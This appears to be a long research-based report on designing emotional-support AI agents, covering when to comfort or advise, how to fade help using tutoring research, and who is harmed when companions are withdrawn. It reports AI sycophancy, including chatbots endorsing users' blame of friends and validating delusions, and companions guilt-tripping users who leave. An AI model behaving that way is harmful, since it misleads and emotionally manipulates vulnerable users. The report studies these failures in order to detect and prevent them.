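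Fourteen users said that PAIR's questions helped it interpret their situation accurately. But it sometimes pushed users towards action too soon. One user said that "sometimes you just want something to listen to you" and found solutions overwhelming. Another sometimes wanted only to hear that things would be okay, while a third wanted a push. Quan and colleagues conclude that an agent should confirm that someone is ready for advice before giving it, unless they have already asked for it, and should go back to listening if they decline. The researchers based this recommendation on interviews and haven't yet tested an agent that follows it.

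Checking readiness matters partly because people often do what a chatbot suggests. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) describes a large randomised trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a language model's advice after one 20-minute session, even on decisions that were hard to reverse. Following the advice had no measurable benefit for their well-being two to three weeks later.

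### When comfort turns into agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. In a support conversation, it is hard to distinguish from kindness. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, separated the two by scoring replies on three behaviours:

- Soothing includes calming the person, treating their feelings as understandable and affirming their worth.
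- Reframing offers another interpretation, explains the reaction or gently questions a moral judgement.
- Endorsing means agreeing with the user about why something happened or who is to blame, or intensifying the emotion.

In the study, GPT-5.6 answered each of 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, once with no persona, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both personas made its replies more soothing. The therapist persona also reframed more and endorsed less, while the friend persona reframed less and endorsed more. The shifts in endorsement were small, up by 0.21 standard deviations for the friend and down by 0.10 for the therapist. Soothing and endorsing were almost unrelated across the replies, so a designer should be able to make an agent warmer without making it more agreeable. Owen's app can do this with its plainly artificial guide. Maureen's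 companion is meant to be a friend, so its makers have more reason to watch for endorsement.

Users' ratings probably won't reveal the problem. The 94 adults who judged a sample of the replies found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. They noticed only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters both identified. Even the trained raters often disagreed about endorsement, with an agreement score of 0.40. Chi and colleagues looked only at first replies and didn't measure whether endorsement harmed anyone.

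Agreement can also be right, since someone whose employer has cheated them may need to hear that it was unfair. The clinicians interviewed in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) were divided about agreeing with clients, and several thought it depended on timing. One said that a helper needs to introduce some challenge later on, and another that constant agreement doesn't challenge people's thinking. Some ChatGPT users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) credited its affirmation with real improvements in mental health, but another described people who withdrew from their friends because ChatGPT kept telling them that the friends were the problem.

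Developers who train an agent against sycophancy need to separate unwarranted agreement from genuine empathy, because penalising all warmth may make the agent cold. *FIGS* (2026) scores the two separately and criticises an earlier sycophancy test for counting acknowledgement of feelings against a model.

An agent can also over-empathise by responding to more distress than the person feels. Eight of PAIR's 19 users said it misjudged the strength of their emotions. One softened her wording so that PAIR wouldn't exaggerate her feelings, and another explained that he was only venting and wasn't angry. PAIR's estimates of how pleasant or unpleasant people felt correlated fairly well with their own ratings (0.67), but its estimates of how worked up they were correlated only weakly (0.24). An agent that reads only text should therefore ask people how upset they are.

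### A procedure for each turn

These theories and experiments suggest six steps. The agent should repeat the safety check throughout the conversation but can skip any other step the user has already settled.

1. Check safety. The agent looks for signs of suicidal thoughts, abuse or delusions before it comforts anyone, because ordinary validation can be dangerous in these cases. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), 73–81% of the validating turns that open-source models produced in delusional conversations were unsafe, compared with 28–38% when users were only distressed. Gentleness can also obscure a warning. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) describes a woman whose partner tracked her location and restricted her friendships. Reddit users called it abuse and told her to leave, while a language model suggested an open conversation about her feelings. If there is danger, the agent should stop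 this procedure, name the danger plainly and help the person reach human help.
2. Validate the feeling in a sentence or two. The agent should use the person's own words for how strong the feeling is, and take no position on facts it can't know.
3. Ask what the person wants. A simple choice will do, such as whether they would like to talk about it or work on it. If they came in asking for advice, the agent shouldn't make them ask twice.
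4. Judge with the person whether the stress can be changed. Most troubles have some parts that can be changed and some that can't. A man caring for his dying mother can't stop the illness, but he may be able to get a night's sleep. If nothing can be changed, the agent can keep listening or offer a way of managing the feeling.
5. Offer one skill. The agent first asks what the person has already tried, since one PAIR user kept getting suggestions that had failed before. The skill has to fit the time and place, because nobody can go for a walk in the middle of a meeting. How much help the agent gives with it should shrink over the weeks.
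6. Return to listening if the person refuses. The agent can leave the offer open for another day. If the same worry comes back every evening, it should mention the pattern kindly and ask whether the person would like to try something different.

None of the experiments tested the whole sequence. The safety check has the most direct evidence. The evidence for asking and for returning to listening comes mainly from interviews, and the fourth step relies on a theory with mixed support.

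### One message, three ways of answering

On a Monday evening in late January, Owen types: "They asked about the overspend and I just froze. They all think I'm a fraud."

If the agent only comforts Owen, it says that freezing in front of eight people is horrible and that anyone would be shaken. He tells it more, and it sympathises again. After twenty minutes he feels better and makes dinner. But he still doesn't know what to do if someone asks about the overspend next week, and he will probably need the agent to comfort him again then.

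If the agent advises too early, its first reply to Owen has one line of sympathy and five tips: breathing slowly, rehearsing, getting more sleep, challenging negative thoughts and asking for the agenda in advance. The last tip is exactly what he needs, but he has just been humiliated, and the list makes his problem sound easy. He types "yeah, I know" and closes the app.

To do the two in sequence, the agent first says, "That sounds awful, and it makes sense that you're still shaken." It then asks whether he wants to talk about it or think about next Monday. He wants to talk. As he describes the meeting, the agent learns that he knew the figures but hadn't expected the question. The agent says it can't know what his colleagues thought, neither confirming nor disputing his belief that they think he is a fraud, and asks what happened next. He remembers that one of them asked him to send the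 spreadsheet round.

Ten minutes later Owen writes that he is dreading next week. The agent asks if he would like to work on that now, and he says yes. It asks whether he can find out beforehand what people will want to know. He says his manager has the agenda by Friday. The agent suggests asking for it, and Owen writes the message to his manager himself. They can discuss the thought about being a fraud another evening. If he had said he was too tired to plan, the agent would have gone back to listening and asked again later in the week.

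### Signs of each error in transcripts

A team that reviews conversations can look for these signs:

| Error | In the agent's messages | In the user's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort only | Sympathetic phrases recur; it promises that things will be fine; it never asks what the person could do | The same worry returns for weeks in much the same words; the user asks "are you sure?" |
| Advice too early | A suggestion comes before any question; it sends several tips at once; it repeats ideas that have already failed | Replies shrink to "I know"; the user restates the feeling more strongly, or leaves |
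| Agreement in place of validation | It states what absent people think or intend; it approves a plan without asking about it; it confirms a harsh or inflated view of the user | The user cites the agent as proof of being right; guesses about other people harden into facts |

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) adds a sign that matters especially for companion apps: the agent confirms false beliefs about its own feelings or its special connection with the user. Reviewers can also test difficult cases through role-play. In one test from *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), someone plays a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder who keeps asking for reassurance, to see whether the chatbot keeps giving it or gently limits it and encourages the user to tolerate some uncertainty.

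No company can have clinicians read every conversation, so an AI will have to do much of the reviewing. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) warns that supportive language can mislead AI judges. But the two AI judges in Chi's study agreed fairly well with the trained raters about endorsement, with scores of 0.63 and 0.65, when they had a detailed list of behaviours to look for. So it is better to ask an AI judge whether a reply claims to know what Owen's colleagues think than whether the reply is supportive. Trained people should check a sample of the AI judge's answers and read several weeks of the same user's conversations together, since a single evening of comfort may be just what that person needed.

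## Reducing help as the user's skill grows

By March, Owen should need less help with his breathing than he did in January, and the agent has to judge when to reduce that help. Tutoring programs make the same kind of decision when they teach algebra and programming, so a designer can borrow their methods. But the evidence that gradually reducing help, or "fading", improves learning is limited and comes almost entirely from teaching.

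### How tutoring software decides

*Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring* (Wood and Wood, 1999) describes QUADRATIC, an algebra program for 14- and 15-year-olds that uses contingent tutoring with five levels of hint. After a level 3 hint, the next hint is at level 2 if the pupil succeeds, or level 4 if the pupil asks for more help. When a learner has needed a lot of help with one problem, human tutors may also offer a little with the next before the learner asks.

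CoMeT, a programming tutor built on a language model, cuts its help more sharply. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, divide each task into the few decisions that the program depends on, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. When a learner is stuck on a decision, CoMeT first names it and points to where the answer can be found. Next it gives a specific hint, and then it works through a similar, smaller problem. If none of this helps, it makes that one decision itself and moves on. With r for the current level of help, the rule is:

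- r returns to 1 if the learner used the last round of help.
- r rises by 1 if the learner didn't use it.
- r stays the same if the learner only asked something the tutor could simply answer.

So a learner who succeeds at level 3 goes straight back to level 1, whereas QUADRATIC would move them to level 2. CoMeT's rule suits programming, because someone who gets stuck again can get another hint within seconds. Owen may have to wait a week for his next meeting, so the agent should probably lower its help one level at a time.

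Both programs address what education researchers call the assistance dilemma. People don't learn when they get too much help, even if they succeed, or when they get too little and fail. The right amount also changes with experience. In the expertise reversal effect, instructions that help a beginner hinder someone more skilled, who has to reconcile them with a method that already works. Once Owen has found his own breathing rhythm, a voice counting at a different pace distracts him.

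Faded worked examples reduce help step by step. The teacher first shows a problem with its full solution, then leaves out the last step for the learner to fill in, then the last two, until the learner solves the whole problem. An agent could teach Owen to reappraise a thought in the same way. It would first show him someone else's frightening thought, the evidence for and against it, and a fairer version. The next time, Owen would write the fairer version himself. Later he would write the evidence too, and finally he would start from a thought of his own. In *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, Pavlik and Koedinger cite a 2008 project as showing benefits from examples that faded at each student's own pace.

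### Whether fading improves learning

The largest direct test of contingent tutoring, a Utrecht replication of a 1978 experiment with wooden blocks, found no advantage for it. *What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tutors followed their instructions 68.9% of the time, compared with 70% in the original, so careless tutoring is an unlikely explanation. According to Hendrick, the three groups that did not receive contingent tutoring performed much like the corresponding groups in 1978. Only the eight children who received contingent tutoring in the original experiment stood out, and they had attempted the task far more often than the children in the replication, so they may have been unusually keen.

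Research on teaching software has found similar results. *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017) combined 144 experiments in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Scaffolding improved learning by 0.46 standard deviations on average, a moderate effect. The effect did not differ significantly based on whether the help changed over time or what made it change.

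That is weaker evidence against fading than it sounds. Of the 333 outcomes in the analysis, 216 came from software whose help never changed, 43 from software that could both add and withdraw help, and only 12 from software that just withdrew it. The analysis also compared separate experiments, which differed in many other ways.

Two smaller analyses by the same team provide evidence against fading help on a fixed schedule. In Belland, Walker and colleagues' *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics*, which covered 35 studies, help that adapted to students' performance had a larger effect than help that faded on a fixed schedule. In *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education*, even help that never faded did better than help that faded on a fixed schedule. The larger analysis didn't confirm these differences, but none of the three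 supports fading on a fixed schedule.

These studies measured how much students learned. A support agent has another reason to reduce its help, because it can't find out whether Owen can cope alone if it helps him every time.

Hou's study of CoMeT, a tutor that adjusts how much it helps, offers some evidence about how fading feels to the learner. In the study, 131 adults wrote three short programs, each with a different tutor. On a five-point scale, their average frustration was 2.02 with a tutor that did whatever they asked, 2.44 with CoMeT and 2.73 with a tutor that only asked questions. Both CoMeT and the question-only tutor could give the full answer, for instance when a learner gave up. This happened in 6.1% of sessions with CoMeT and 16.0% with the question-only tutor. So adjusting help seems to annoy people less than refusing it. But the learners did everything in one sitting, and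 the study didn't test what they could do later without a tutor.

*Evidence-Decision-Feedback* (Cohn, Guo and colleagues, 2026) followed students for longer. It tested Copa, a language-model agent, in a Nashville high school science class that met weekly for six weeks. Working in 33 pairs, students built computer models of a moving truck and a delivery drone. Copa tracked each pair's progress, and students could ask it for help at any time. They asked less often as their mastery of a task rose, with a rank correlation of −0.26 (−1 would mean that requests fell at every step, and 0 that there was no pattern). About 59% of the help came while mastery was below 40%.

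Cohn and colleagues interpret this as growing independence, and students also got better at explaining their models. But the correlation is weak, and there was no comparison group. The pairs may have spent more of their time at low mastery. Some may also have given up on Copa, since students were often frustrated when it wouldn't give direct answers, and they rated the usefulness of its suggestions 2.77 out of 5. Copa's own help also didn't clearly fade as mastery rose. It asked fewer questions to check understanding, but it suggested concrete actions more often.

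No published trial appears to have tested planned fading in an emotional support agent. Therabot's daily prompts stopped for everyone after four weeks, so no group kept receiving them for comparison. The pain programme for veterans moved patients to shorter calls as they improved, but it did this to ration therapists' time. The remaining evidence is mostly about what users say they want. In Liu and Ishfaq's *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), for example, most of the young adults wanted an agent to step away gradually. The methods below are therefore proposals, and a company that adopts them should test them.

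### A ladder of help for one skill

The five levels of help in Wood's lecture describe what a tutor does from one moment to the next. To reduce help over weeks, an agent needs levels that change more slowly and set how much it does by default. The table shows such levels for slow breathing before a meeting.

| Rung | What the agent does | What Owen does | When to try the next rung |
|---|---|---|---|
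| Lead | Counts each breath | Follows the count | He has kept up without losing his place on two Mondays |
| Prompt | Sends one reminder before the meeting | Does the exercise himself | He has started soon after the reminder on two Mondays |
| Ask | Asks on Sunday what he will try if his heart races | Makes the plan | His plans include breathing without a hint, and he carries them out |
| Review | Stays silent until the meeting is over, then asks what he did | Does everything | The agent has good evidence that he can manage alone |

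Moving down one of the first three rungs is a small risk because the agent can go back the following week if Owen struggles, so two successes are enough to justify trying. Ending the reviews requires much better evidence, because after that the agent may not hear about a bad Monday.

The agent can still give more help than the current rung provides. If Owen is on the third rung but writes from the office toilets that he can't breathe, it should count for him immediately. CoMeT's safety valve similarly opens sooner when a learner shows distress. Hou and colleagues recommend that tutors like theirs wait until the learner explicitly says they are giving up, because otherwise the people who most need practice will avoid it. That makes sense in a programming lesson, but a support agent should respond to the distress itself, even if it sometimes helps a person who could have managed without it.

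A ladder should cover one skill at a time, because Owen may be on the last rung for breathing and the first for reappraising thoughts. Koedinger and Aleven (2021), in *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors*, explain that their mathematics programs keep a separate estimate for each small piece of knowledge. The programs' records sometimes reveal a skill that teachers had overlooked. For example, students who struggled with the area of an irregular shape needed practice in splitting it into simpler ones, and they learned more from a version of the program that taught this explicitly. Similarly, if Owen always remembers to breathe slowly but only once his hands are shaking, he may need to practice noticing the panic early, and more breathing practice won't help much.

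### Estimating whether he has learned it

Mathematics tutors usually make these estimates with Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1995. The program never observes a skill directly, so it calculates the probability that the learner has it and updates that probability after every attempt. The calculation needs four numbers, here with invented values for Owen's breathing:

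- The prior, p, is the probability that he has the skill before the first attempt: 0.30.
- The learning rate, t, is the chance that he acquires it during one practice if he didn't have it: 0.15.
- The slip rate, s, is the chance that he fails even though he has it: 0.15.
- The guess rate, g, is the chance that he succeeds without it: 0.25.

After a success, the program first revises its estimate of whether he already had the skill:

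q = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

It then allows for the chance that he has just learned it:

new p = q + (1 − q)t

Suppose Owen gets through a meeting without the agent's help. The numerator is 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255, and the denominator is 0.255 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.430. So q is 0.593, and allowing for learning raises it to 0.654, which becomes the prior for the following Monday.

The guess rate matters a great deal. Few pupils guess the right answer in algebra, but panic often passes by itself, so Owen may feel better ten minutes into a meeting even if he hasn't learned to breathe slowly. The table shows what happens if the guess rate is 60%.

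| Unaided successes | Estimate if g = 0.25 | Estimate if g = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

Each success multiplies the odds that he has the skill by 3.4 (0.85 ÷ 0.25) with the lower guess rate, but by only 1.4 with the higher one. If panic passed by itself 85% of the time, as often as it passes when he uses the skill, a success would provide no evidence that he has it.

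Even 0.75 is a generous estimate, because it depends partly on a learning rate of 0.15 that the designer chose and nobody has measured for coping skills. At that rate, the estimate would reach 0.57 after three practices even if the agent had no information about how they went.

### What follows for a fading rule

Tutoring programs often treat a skill as mastered when the estimated probability that the learner knows it reaches 0.95. Owen passes that mark after three unaided successes if the guess rate is 0.25, but needs seven if it is 0.60. With one meeting a week, an agent that used the 0.25 rate from algebra tutoring would stop its reviews a month too early.

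The agent can estimate the guess rate by asking Owen, before teaching him anything, how often his panic fades on its own. If that happened at six of his last ten meetings, 0.60 is a reasonable value.

A better solution is to count only successes that rarely happen by luck. For example, the agent could count a success only when Owen notices his heart racing, starts the breathing himself and stays in the room, rather than whenever the panic passes. This lowers the guess rate, so each success is stronger evidence of skill. Success in a different setting, such as April's client call, is also less likely to be luck than success on another quiet Monday.

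Successes with help shouldn't count towards ending the reviews. Koedinger and Aleven's programs follow the same principle by giving a student who needed help another chance to show mastery without it. For Owen, having the app open in his pocket counts as help.

The agent also has to interpret Owen's answers. Hou and colleagues examined 515 occasions on which CoMeT reduced its help, and only 282 of them followed an answer to its question. CoMeT later had to make 28.8% of the decisions that were still open when it cut back if the learner's message had been about the right problem, and 40.3% if it hadn't. The share was no lower after longer, more detailed messages. So if the agent asks Owen what he did when his heart raced and he replies at length about the agenda, it has learned nothing about his breathing and should ask again.

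Hou found that CoMeT was least likely to have to step in again after learners merely told it they were fine, though this covers only 49 decisions. The result probably doesn't apply to emotional support. A programming tutor can check by running the program, but when Owen says he's fine, he may be coping or he may want to end the conversation.

### By calendar, by estimate or by choice

An agent can decide when to reduce help in three main ways.

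| Rule | How it would work for Owen | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | The agent stops leading after week 4 and stops reminding him after week 8 | He knows what to expect, and it needs no data | It ignores whether he has learned anything |
| Estimated skill | The agent moves down a rung when his record is good enough | It adjusts to his pace | A wrong guess rate makes it fade too early |
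| User's choice | Owen says when he wants less help | He stays in charge | He may keep help he no longer needs, or refuse help he does need |

Reducing help on a fixed schedule has the weakest support from research on teaching. It also fits emotional life badly, because a reduction planned for week 8 may fall in a difficult week, such as the one when the user's manager leaves.

Letting users choose how much help they get has mixed results. Among the 42 pupils who used QUADRATIC, those who knew little algebra learned more if they asked for help more often, while asking made no clear difference for the others. But people don't always choose what helps them learn. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off an AI tutor's restrictions on giving help when they had the option.

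The best arrangement for Owen combines all three. The agent uses the estimate to decide when to suggest less help, and Owen decides whether to accept. The calendar only ensures that the agent raises the question, perhaps once a month, so that he doesn't stay on the first rung because nobody mentioned it. When the agent suggests a change, it should give its reason in ordinary words: "You've started the breathing yourself for the last four Mondays. Shall I stop sending the reminder?" It should also tell him that he can have the reminder back.

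### Less help is different from less access

An agent can reduce its help by doing less in each conversation, by starting fewer conversations, or by limiting when the user can open the app. The ladder covers the first two and never locks Owen out. Designers should be very reluctant to lock users out.

If the agent reduces help too soon within a conversation, it sees the user struggle and can correct the mistake within a minute. It can't do that if it restricts access too soon, because it doesn't see the user struggling. For some users, discussed in the next section, even milder reductions in help would be unsafe.

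A drawback of open access is that Owen may credit his success to the phone in his pocket. He can address this by choosing to attend some meetings without it, as he did in March. That gives him the same practice as a lockout would, but he can change his mind after a terrible night.

The agent should remain as comforting as before, even as it gives less instruction. As Owen learns, it can stop counting his breaths, but it should be just as kind when he has had a bad day. If its replies become shorter and cooler whenever the estimate of his skill rises, he will learn that he gets less sympathy as he improves, and he may start to describe his weeks as worse than they were.

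### Signs of bad timing

When the agent reduces its help too early, people tend to ask for that help again. If it asks Owen "What will you try?", he might reply "just count for me". One such request means little, but after three in a row the agent should return to the previous level of help. Owen may also stop reporting what he did, wait longer during a panic before he writes, or begin to miss meetings. Missed meetings are the most worrying sign, because avoidance reduces his distress and can look like progress on his mood chart.

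Repeating a prompt that didn't work is unlikely to solve the problem. CoMeT's learners resolved their difficulty right after its first attempt to help in 37.0% of cases, but right after its third in only 21.8%. Some of the drop is because harder cases were the ones that reached a third attempt. Still, if Owen ignores two reminders, the agent should ask what got in the way before it sends another.

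When the agent reduces its help too late, the user does the work before it can help. Owen finishes the exercise while the agent is still explaining it, skips the instructions, or says he already knows them. He might also describe every step correctly but still open the app before trying any of them, or keep thanking the agent for results he achieved himself. In all these cases, the agent can suggest the next rung and ask him to describe his own part in the last success.

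A drop in the number of sessions could accompany either mistake, or good timing. The agent needs to know what happened at the meetings.

### When the panic comes back

Owen's panic returned in May after the finance director's criticism. Clinicians distinguish a lapse, which is a single slip, from a relapse, which is a return to the old pattern. Knowledge tracing can help an agent avoid treating the first as the second. After a failure, the revised estimate is:

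q = ps ÷ [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

With the lower guess rate and the same allowance for learning as before, the estimated probability that Owen has the skill falls from 0.97 to 0.88 after one failure, 0.66 after a second and 0.39 after a third, which is not far above where he began. So after one bad Monday he very likely still has the skill, and starting again from the first rung would suggest to him that he had lost it. After three, the agent should offer to lead the exercise again.

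The calculation treats every meeting as equally hard, which is unfair to Owen. Failing when he is criticized in public is weaker evidence that he has lost the skill than failing in an ordinary Monday meeting. The agent should ask him what was different about the meeting before it changes his rung.

The standard version of knowledge tracing also assumes that people never forget. A designer can add forgetting by lowering the estimate each week the user doesn't practice. If Owen's estimate falls by 3% a week from 0.97, it drops below 0.80 after seven weeks. That would be a good time for a booster session, a short practice session held after regular help has ended. The 3% is invented, and a company would have to measure the real rate.

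Pupils in Collins's small pilot study regained their lost reading scores after one session, which is encouraging, but coping is a different skill. Boosters for coping should involve using the skill in a real situation, since chatting about how things are going doesn't exercise it. They could also come before predictable trouble, such as the annual budget presentation. Owen should agree to them in advance and be able to cancel them, or they become another way for an app to bring people back.

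When someone returns after weeks away, the agent can follow a simple order:

1. Check for danger and respond to the distress.
2. Ask what helped last time.
3. If they can't remember, remind them of one thing from their own record.
4. If that isn't enough, lead the exercise in the same conversation.
5. Check in once before the next difficult event, even if they don't ask.
6. Return to the earlier rung as soon as they manage again.

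The fifth step follows the human tutors' habit of offering a little help after a learner has needed a lot. The agent must keep a record of what worked, so if a company deletes users' history when they stop paying, they would have to start from the beginning. In May, Owen needed only the third step.

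## Users for whom withdrawing support does harm

If the agent reduces Owen's help too early, he has a bad Monday, says so and gets the help back. The mistake does him little harm because his panic passes and he has a colleague to ring. Other users may be harmed much more and have nobody to tell.

### Who could come to harm

People in acute crisis are at the greatest risk. Someone with suicidal thoughts may have nobody else to write to at night, and a suggestion to try coping alone could feel like another rejection. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, list suicidal thoughts, severe depression, substance use and recent crises as reasons for a longer taper, earlier referral and, where possible, human oversight. This advice is based on expert judgement rather than a trial, but it is enough to act on because the possible harm is death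 and the benefit of reducing support a few weeks sooner is small.

People with recurrent or chronic illness may look ready to stop only because the support is working. Doctors face this problem with maintenance treatment, which patients continue after recovery to prevent another episode. The idea that an emotional support agent can prevent an episode is conjecture, and a relapse after withdrawal wouldn't prove it. Kelly and colleagues point out that symptoms can return because the illness came back, because the person lost support, or because the benefit was never going to last.

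An agent that steps back from newly bereaved people may add a second loss. It also can't decide when to step back by checking whether they have mastered a skill, because grief isn't a task that people get better at each week. No study appears to have tested what happens when an agent gradually withdraws during bereavement, so this argument is entirely theoretical.

When an agent withdraws, people with nobody else to turn to can lose their only support. There is some indirect evidence for this. Psychiatric patients who felt dependent on their care mostly felt they had no alternative to it. Wang and colleagues expect the effect of withdrawal to depend on whether the user has trusted people or services available. Kelly and colleagues add that people in rural or poor areas often don't, so the same fading rule could do more harm there than in a city with many therapists.

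Some disabled and autistic people use an agent as a long-term aid, and withdrawing it makes no more sense than taking away a pair of glasses. The evidence is a single detailed case. *Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) followed Andrea, an autistic businesswoman, by email and direct messages for several months. She called her Replika companion, Xander, her first real friendship in decades. Xander suited her because they communicated in writing, she could talk in her own way, and she had company during sensory meltdowns. Then an update changed Xander's speech, gender and memory. Andrea tried not to cry in front of her husband. She refused to delete Xander and kept paying for the service, and she couldn't connect with other chatbots in the same way. One woman from a Replika forum can't represent autistic people in general, many of whom may want to learn a skill and leave. But a designer who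 counted her months of use as a failure to progress would miss how the companion helped her.

The last group, people strongly attached to an agent, overlaps with all the others. It is also the only group with substantial research, because companies have repeatedly taken companions away.

### What happened when companions disappeared or changed

On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with users now replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared posts in user communities before and after the change and found mourning and deteriorating mental health. Reddit moderators posted links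 to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let users who had joined before February return to the old version.

The comparison is better evidence than a few anecdotes because it has a before and an after. But upset people post more, so a forum's posts can get sadder without the average user feeling worse. De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed 101 Replika users, who felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. They recruited the users from Replika forums, where the most devoted are likely to be.

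When the companion app Soulmate shut down later that year, Jaime Banks of Syracuse University questioned 58 of its users in the days before and after. Most experienced the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. Syracuse University reports that a few people were only disappointed while others were deeply distraught, and that many comforted each other in online forums.

Losing access to a general-purpose chatbot can cause the same reaction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, Reddit users mourned it as a friend, a therapist or a mother, according to Princeton CITP's *Emotional Reliance on AI*. One wrote, "I lost my only friend overnight." OpenAI partly reversed the change within a week, then retired GPT-4o in 2026. These posts show that some people were badly hurt, but not how many.

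Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, tried to explain why people react so differently to similar events. They closely read about 800 posts from five Reddit communities about AI companions. People who thought the loss of their companion could be reversed tended to get stuck trying to repair it by reloading old conversations, rewriting prompts or moving the companion to another platform. One user who did this repeatedly, knowing it wouldn't work, described an addiction to a "cyclical sequence of pain". People who believed the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

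Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure more easily. One had realised through a companion that they were transgender, came out, and left because they didn't want to spend their new life hiding in a digital space. But leaving by choice could still hurt. A married man deleted an app in which he had played a prince with a loyal female knight, because it was taking up more and more of his time. He wrote that he felt empty and broken afterwards.

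Advance notice may reduce the harm of ending support. In *No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 26 people talked to an AI companion that then ended either without warning or after advance notice. Those who got notice felt significantly less loss, especially less sadness. The benefit was larger for people who had responded to the companion as if it were a person (1.55 standard deviations) than for the others (0.81), but both figures are very uncertain because each group had so few participants. The experiment also didn't include anyone who had confided in the companion for as long as two years. Still, notice is easy to give, and Kim and colleagues found no sign that it hurt the business.

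A company that has to change or close an agent therefore has good reason to tell users early. Hollis suggests giving 30 days' notice before a major personality change and letting users keep an older version. Kelly and colleagues recommend reminding users repeatedly and giving them an export of their conversations, skills and coping plan. For Owen, a single page with the breathing exercise and the Friday agenda would be enough.

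Research on losing or altering AI companions is thin. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, screened 977 records and found only 14 suitable studies, half of them purely qualitative. The studies found associations between disruption and distress but couldn't establish cause. Researchers mostly identified anxiety and withdrawal by coding what users wrote online, not through clinical diagnosis.

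### Why sudden loss is weak evidence about fading

Replika's users lost something overnight, without agreeing to it, and for seven weeks they had no dependable way to get it back. The companion also began to rebuff them. Planned fading should differ on all these points, so this evidence does not show that agents should never withdraw support. Kim's experiment isolated the effect of warning, but nobody appears to have isolated the effect of consent or of a slower pace.

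Counselling is a closer comparison. Kelly and colleagues describe an interview study where clients who had agreed to finish felt prepared and found the ending natural. Clients whose counsellor ended it, or who were forced to stop, felt less ready, disappointed and worried. Kelly and colleagues also note that fixed-length therapies have lower dropout than open-ended ones, so telling people at the start that help will shrink doesn't necessarily drive them away. Neither finding proves that agreement makes an ending safe. Clients who agree to finish are probably doing better already, just as the Reddit users who left their companions may have been readier to go.

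The research on sudden loss doesn't show whether fading is harmful or safe. A slow withdrawal could be worse than a sudden one in one respect. Kelly and colleagues warn about "zombie AI", an agent that remains available while its personality or responsiveness changes. An agent that fades by growing curt would gradually do to its users what Replika did in a day, but the comparison is much weaker if the agent stays kind.

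### When carrying on is the harm

Some users are instead at risk of relying on an agent too much. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, analysed 318 posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using the chatbots for support or creative play. They later described needing to use them more, feeling bad without them, and quitting and then returning. They also reported losing sleep, doing worse at school and drifting away from people they knew.

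The researchers found these posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "quit", so the posts can't show how common the problem is. But they do show that a teenager can want to stop and fail. Recognising the harm, getting involved in offline life again, or running into new restrictions on the platform helped. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a larger analysis of 3,930 posts relevant to teenagers, found comfort and a chance to explore one's identity alongside dependence. Users who knew the companion was artificial could still feel guilt or grief.

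In November 2025 Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban much needed, but they found users who called it "absolute hell". Taking an agent away can be right even when it hurts users, so their distress alone doesn't prove that the company should restore access.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates people hooked on escapist roleplay from those hooked on artificial companions or on endless questions. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that deleting the app had mixed results and that willpower often failed. Writing fan fiction or drawing worked well for the roleplayers, because it gave them stories without the chatbot. An agent helping such a user leave should therefore ask what the chats provide before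 reducing them.

The companion can also make leaving harder. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes Replika users who felt guilty and ashamed about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle, and companions that responded by saying they were hurt or afraid. A designer has to remove that pressure before interpreting a user's return or distress.

### Whether these bonds amount to attachment or addiction

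Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. In attachment theory, people who are attached to someone want to stay close to them, turn to them when distressed, feel secure enough because of them to explore the world, and suffer when separated. According to Harvard's summary of De Freitas's work, users of AI companions show all four signs. One study cited in the summary involved 14 Replika users, who made the companion part of their daily routine.

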